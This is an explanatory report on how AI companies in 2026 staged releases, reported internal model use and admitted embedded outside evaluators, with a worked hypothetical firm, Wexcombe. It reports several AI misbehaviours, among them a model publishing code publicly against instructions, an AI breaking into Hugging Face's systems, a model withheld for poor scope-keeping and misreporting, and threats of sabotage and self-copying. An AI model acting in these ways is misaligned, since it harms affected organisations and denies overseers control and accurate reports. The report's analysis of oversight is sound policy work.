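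This account is good evidence that limited use can reveal problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence that OpenAI fixed them. The company doesn't say how many situations it replayed, and concedes that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. It also designed the safeguards with those failures in mind, so different failures would be a harder test. On 21 July, the day after the account appeared, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. The break-in happened in a different setting and doesn't contradict what OpenAI wrote about the long-running model, but improving the safeguards around one internal use had evidently not secured the others.

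Limiting access to employees also didn't keep all the effects inside the company. In one failure, the model published code on a public website despite instructions to share the results only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. An internal stage therefore needs strict limits on what the system can reach as well as on who can use it.

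### When the new model is only slightly better

Some people doubt that staged release adds much when a new model is only slightly more capable than models the public already has, because criminals can do little with it that they couldn't do before. If the company has also tested thoroughly for dangerous abilities, left a margin for error and monitored for misuse, the stages may only delay a useful product. On this view, staged release becomes important once a small gain in ability could make a catastrophe possible.

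The argument is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't account for faults. CrowdStrike's update was routine and added little to what the software could do. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Both updates made the product worse in a way its makers hadn't measured. The long-running model was a larger step, at least in persistence, and tests designed for models that gave up sooner didn't reveal what that persistence would lead to.

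A menu change is plainly small, so Wexcombe can reduce the stages to an hour of automated comparison. With new weights, Wexcombe uses the first stages partly to find out whether the change is small.

### Pressure to keep going

Stopping a rollout can cause problems that everyone in the company sees, such as a missed launch date or customers leaving for a competitor, but usually nobody can count the harm it prevented. A manager under pressure can also weaken a stopping rule without openly breaking it, by cutting the wait from four days to two or deciding that a borderline answer wasn't a serious fault.

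Companies were under clear pressure to release quickly in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. OpenAI released its model two days before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November. The timing doesn't prove that any company shortened its checks, but a team that paused its rollout for two weeks that month would have seen all its main rivals launch.

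On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

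Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost of the pause, though, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

Wexcombe can protect its stopping rules by making them harder to change. The release manager's pay shouldn't depend on launch dates, and anyone who wants to shorten a wait or raise a limit during a rollout should have to explain why in writing to someone outside the product team. These measures don't remove the pressure to relax the rules, but they make a named person accountable for doing so.

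### How companies staged or withheld models in 2026

The random 1 percent in Wexcombe's plan is suited to finding faults. It does little to prevent misuse, because an attacker with 100 accounts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one into the first public stage. Developers worried about misuse have instead chosen early users by who they are.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, beginning in June with what it called a "small group of trusted partners" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*). The US government had requested this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). That gave someone outside the company the power to hold up the rollout, which an internal stopping rule cannot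 do. It also gave officials a say over which businesses could use a new product first.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to extend access over the following weeks to every customer it had approved for advanced security work. Anthropic released two versions with different safeguards and different access. TecAdmin describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, with Fable open to the public and Mythos, which has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mostly limited to organisations that pass a check. This arrangement lets the public use most of the model's abilities immediately, but it depends on Fable's safeguards holding up against people who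 couldn't get Mythos.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. In late September it said that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. A company gives up a lot by withholding a finished model shortly before its launch, so the decision is fairly strong evidence that concerns about a model's behaviour can still stop a release at OpenAI.

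Both companies also delayed training. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind would wait for more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company had also postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough.

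Anthropic also plans to add a stage inside the company, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Waiting addresses the worry that a faulty model could influence its successor before anyone has examined it. But the failures of OpenAI's long-running model appeared only when people gave it real work, so the wait will be most useful if Anthropic's staff use the new model for other tasks during that time, under close monitoring.

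## Reporting to outsiders between releases

Outsiders benefit from a company's tests and logs only if the company shares the results. Developers mostly share them in a system card published when they release a model. They could also report before they start using a model internally, report at fixed intervals, or let outside evaluators work on their premises. The choice largely determines how long a risky model can be in use before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

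### How long a new model can go unreported

Suppose Wexcombe publishes a risk report every quarter, describing the risks from its models and its measures against them. A model that enters internal use the day after a report will go unreported for about 91 days. If new models are equally likely to enter internal use on any day, the average delay is about 45 days. Reports also take time to write. If each one describes the company as it was 30 days earlier, the longest delay grows to about 121 days and the average to about 75.

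If Wexcombe reports only at release, a model that staff use for six months beforehand goes unreported for those six months, and a model that the company never releases is never reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists four unreleased Anthropic models. Training ended between July and October 2026 for three of them, and the fourth dates back to 2022.

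If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. A regulator who relies on the last report may therefore have in mind a considerably weaker system than the one in use.

| When outsiders learn about a model | Longest time it can go unreported | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before public release | All of its internal use, or for good | The release |
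| Before internal deployment | No time at all | Internal use, if the law gives them that power |
| Every quarter | About 91 days, plus writing time | Nothing directly |
| Through evaluators inside the company | Perhaps days for the evaluators, but until their next report for everyone else | Nothing, unless the company or the law lets them |

### Why a release date makes a poor deadline

Shortly before a launch, managers press everyone to finish whatever could delay it. If that includes a risk assessment, staff will probably finish it on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers will drop more useful work to help. A report due on a fixed date, such as 31 March, doesn't hold up a product, so there is less reason to rush it.

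Critics of release-tied requirements also think most of the danger from advanced AI comes from internal use. By the time of a public release, staff have usually had the model for weeks or months, and someone could already have stolen it. A rule that applies only at release may encourage people to act as if everything before release were safe, even if they know better.

Such a rule also does not cover a model that the company does not release. This gap matters most when internal models are far ahead of public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate, or when a company's engineers mostly manage teams of AI agents.

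The critics would prefer a quarterly report. It would also cover an unreleased model if that model was clearly more capable than the public ones and had been used internally for longer than a set period. Companies could be allowed a few months' delay so that they wouldn't have to reveal their next product. A weaker version would give companies about a month after each release to publish a report.

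Requiring a report before internal deployment would close the gap, but the rush would be worse because the company's own researchers would be waiting for the model. It is also hard to say when internal deployment begins if staff try out snapshots during training. And companies would strongly resist describing models they haven't announced.

With quarterly reports, some models will be in use before anyone has reported on them, so the company and its regulators have to treat results from an older model as evidence about a newer one. That is reasonable if progress is fairly steady and the safeguards would still be adequate for any model the company might plausibly train in the next several months, ideally six. To remain adequate for six months at the current doubling time, Wexcombe's safeguards would have to cope with models that can do tasks 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to two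 months, they would have to cope with tasks eight times as long, and the company would have to report about every 45 days to keep task length from growing more than 1.7 times between reports.

The margin is the weakest part of the proposal. Small improvements can suddenly make a model much more dangerous, as with the 20-step cyberattack, so a company can't easily show that it has a margin. The critics also concede that a separate reporting routine may be too hard to establish, since companies are already used to system cards.

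### Theft, misuse and misaligned goals before deployment

The case for examining models earlier than at release goes back at least to January 2025, when METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* questioned the comparison with ordinary products. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because an unsold car endangers almost nobody, but a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines.

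Unlike the other two dangers, theft remains possible after a company stops work on a model and ends its internal use, as long as the weights exist. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before training anything stronger. It also asked them to forecast what future models would be able to do, test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and protect whistleblowers. It still considered tests before public release necessary, but not sufficient. It also accepted that openness reduces security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of.

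In early 2025 the third danger was mostly a prediction. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face during internal testing, and Anthropic's models have reached real systems in the same way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models for deception and wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though the order of events supports it.

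### A test that can block a release

A regulator can hold back a product because it failed a test, but not because of a quarterly report. Amodei argues for this kind of test in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks requiring only transparency was right in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and detailed rules might have missed the real ones. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules, modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

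Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Legal protections would guard against political favouritism, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

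Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a review of up to 30 days before release. That is short for a full safety evaluation. It is still long by the industry's standards, since by Segreto's rough count OpenAI was releasing a flagship model nearly every 30 days in early 2026.

The power to block a public release wouldn't cover internal use, though the legal waiting period Amodei has since asked for would partly address this.

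A company can combine a release test with periodic reports. Wexcombe could agree on a short list of tests and passing scores with an outside tester, and explain the risks more fully in its next quarterly report. It would then wait for the test results before a launch, but not for the written report, which is the part that rushing is most likely to make worse.

### What the law requires on internal use

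California comes closest to a quarterly rule. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developers choose and report to the office. The public has no right to see them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

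The EU requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories of the code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report when they put a model on the market, and for their most capable models they update it at least every six months. The report should cover how they have used the model to develop or check other models. But no report is due for a model that stays inside the company.

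Researchers have proposed a common standard, so that a developer could write one report on internal use for all three sets of rules. This would save work and let officials compare companies. For example, an official who knew that Wexcombe's agents could merge code without human approval could check whether a rival's agents could too. The standard wouldn't help the public much unless companies also had to publish a version of the report.

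### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that cover its models together. It issued reports in February and August 2026, with separate sections on dangers such as misaligned models, chemical and biological weapons, and AI that automates research. Outside organisations have reviewed some sections.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. The reviewers objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic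 had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of the review, it had run its own tests on the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. The lack of such reports becomes evidence only after a model has been in use for a while, so a reviewer working before release wouldn't have had it. A correct conclusion this time also gives little assurance about the next report, in which the developer may apply the same weak argument to a stronger model.

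The reviewers could test the argument partly because they had seen material that the public had not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of this material, carried over from a previous review: five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

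Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold.

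METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later, and at least two of the three unreleased models finished training between those dates. Even a careful periodic report can therefore go out of date quickly.

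The same day, METR published a broader study based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Using other evidence as well, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. If AI contributed 80 percent of a doubling, it alone raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the earlier rate. That is just below Anthropic's threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be on either side.

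Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. The gap between that figure and a doubling of overall progress suggests that a company shouldn't base a risk assessment on such estimates alone.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though the company let them state their main conclusions about risk. The study includes a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown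 Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk under study.

That is a reasonable defence, but Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to redact details that posed no danger. The right to disclose that redactions affected the evidence is therefore valuable, because it lets readers decide how much to trust a conclusion they can't verify.

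Reviewers don't always have such rights. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter METR review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. But even an unused veto can make reviewers cautious, and readers can't tell whether this one did.

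### Checking several companies at the same time

An outside organisation can also check companies periodically, on its own schedule. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each AI company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a first attempt, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to the most capable internal models they had between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw reasoning.

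A shared assessment period prevents a company from choosing a time when it will look good. It also helps outsiders judge whether a problem is confined to one company or common to all of them. But the pilot was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could have declined to take part.

### What outsiders need to see

A system card describes a model, but many of the risks between releases come from the way a company works. An outside evaluator therefore needs several kinds of access, each with its own cost:

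| Access | What it can reveal | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code and settings | Whether the rules in a report exist in the software | An evaluator could reveal weaknesses or valuable methods |
| Logs and transcripts | What models and people did, including incidents that nobody reported | Records may contain customers' data and trade secrets |
| Models, including unreleased ones | Abilities and faults that the company's own tests missed | The evaluator may use a dangerous model with fewer safeguards |
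| Staff | Which rules people ignore, and where else to look | Employees may mention secrets that have nothing to do with safety |

What an evaluator can conclude from logs depends on who chooses the sample. Suppose an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen sessions of Wexcombe's coding agents and finds no attempt to get round a restriction. By the rule of three, attempts probably occur in fewer than one session in 1,000. If Wexcombe chose the sessions itself, the evaluator couldn't draw that conclusion.

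Gaps in logs can be accidental too. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six days there over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out that data were missing. A reviewer who visited only once would have worked from the incomplete set.

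Each extra reader also adds some risk of theft. Suppose 20 people at Wexcombe can read its training recipes, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised in a given year is about 2 percent. Giving six evaluators the same access raises it to about 2.6 percent. The company can reduce the added risk by giving the evaluators company laptops, keeping the work on its premises and letting them run models without copying the weights.

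What evaluators remember is harder to protect, especially if they later work with a rival. The Indian Express reports that companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Either measure might prevent leaks, but staff may speak less freely to evaluators when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who can work for only one company at a time will find it harder to leave a bad arrangement.

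### Internal audit and levels of assurance

A company can do part of this checking itself. An internal audit team examines whether people follow the company's rules and whether those rules are good enough. It reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines, and it can work all year without sending secrets outside the company. At Wexcombe, it might ask who reads the network logs, how many people have kept access they no longer need, and whether the last three emergency changes later received the full review that the rules require.

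Auditors of this kind examine the organisation, so they don't need to wait for a new model. But they are employees, and the public sees their findings only if the board publishes them. Outside firms also audit management systems. One has audited Anthropic's under an international standard, which doesn't cover the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

Readers also need to know how thorough an audit was. Researchers have proposed assurance levels, from a short, limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Suppose Wexcombe claims that no agent can change its safety filter without human approval. At a low level, an auditor might read the policy and interview the filter team. At a higher level, she might examine a random sample of merged changes and try to bypass the rule. At the highest, she might run her own software to record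 every change to the filter. All three audits could end with the same sentence in a public report, so the report should state the level beside it.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how the evaluation should work.

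Anthropic named its first evaluator within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for access, reporting or funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

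The companies and evaluators then had to agree on what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But a Reuters report in The Indian Express quotes people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic had reportedly softened its position by 8 October.

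### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can redact narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

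Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons on these terms.
- In the second tier they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
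- The third tier, which METR has, adds employee-like access with similar publication rights.

Starting a new evaluator in a lower tier is a sensible security precaution, but evaluators then have to win the company's trust before they can publish freely, and a critical first report might not help them do that.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though the company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic selects its evaluators, whereas bank examiners answer to a government agency that the bank can't dismiss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that the evaluators hold no equity in the company. This removes one conflict of interest, but they still depend on the company for access.

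### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

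Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the measures that control it or its successors. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach, in which a developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. The approach gives evaluators a clear task, but they may miss dangers that the developer's claims don't cover.

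Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the restrictions. Its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception, and will accept no payment. They will have access to at least one internal-only model and a large number of transcripts, though Transluce says this isn't comparable to an employee's access. They can request more and will report which requests OpenAI refused, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. An unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside management will know about any problem with such a model, but the public won't. Reports tied to releases leave the same gap.

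Critics made the same point about the whole programme. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't already approved. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

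Rules on publishing what employees say may matter as much as rules on whom evaluators can meet. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which the team can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can say so. This protects the company from having one employee's mistake published as fact. But it also lets the company block an accurate account of a problem that left no other evidence, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

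Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, because OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The terms support both judgements. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, after the pilot, but they haven't settled the details.
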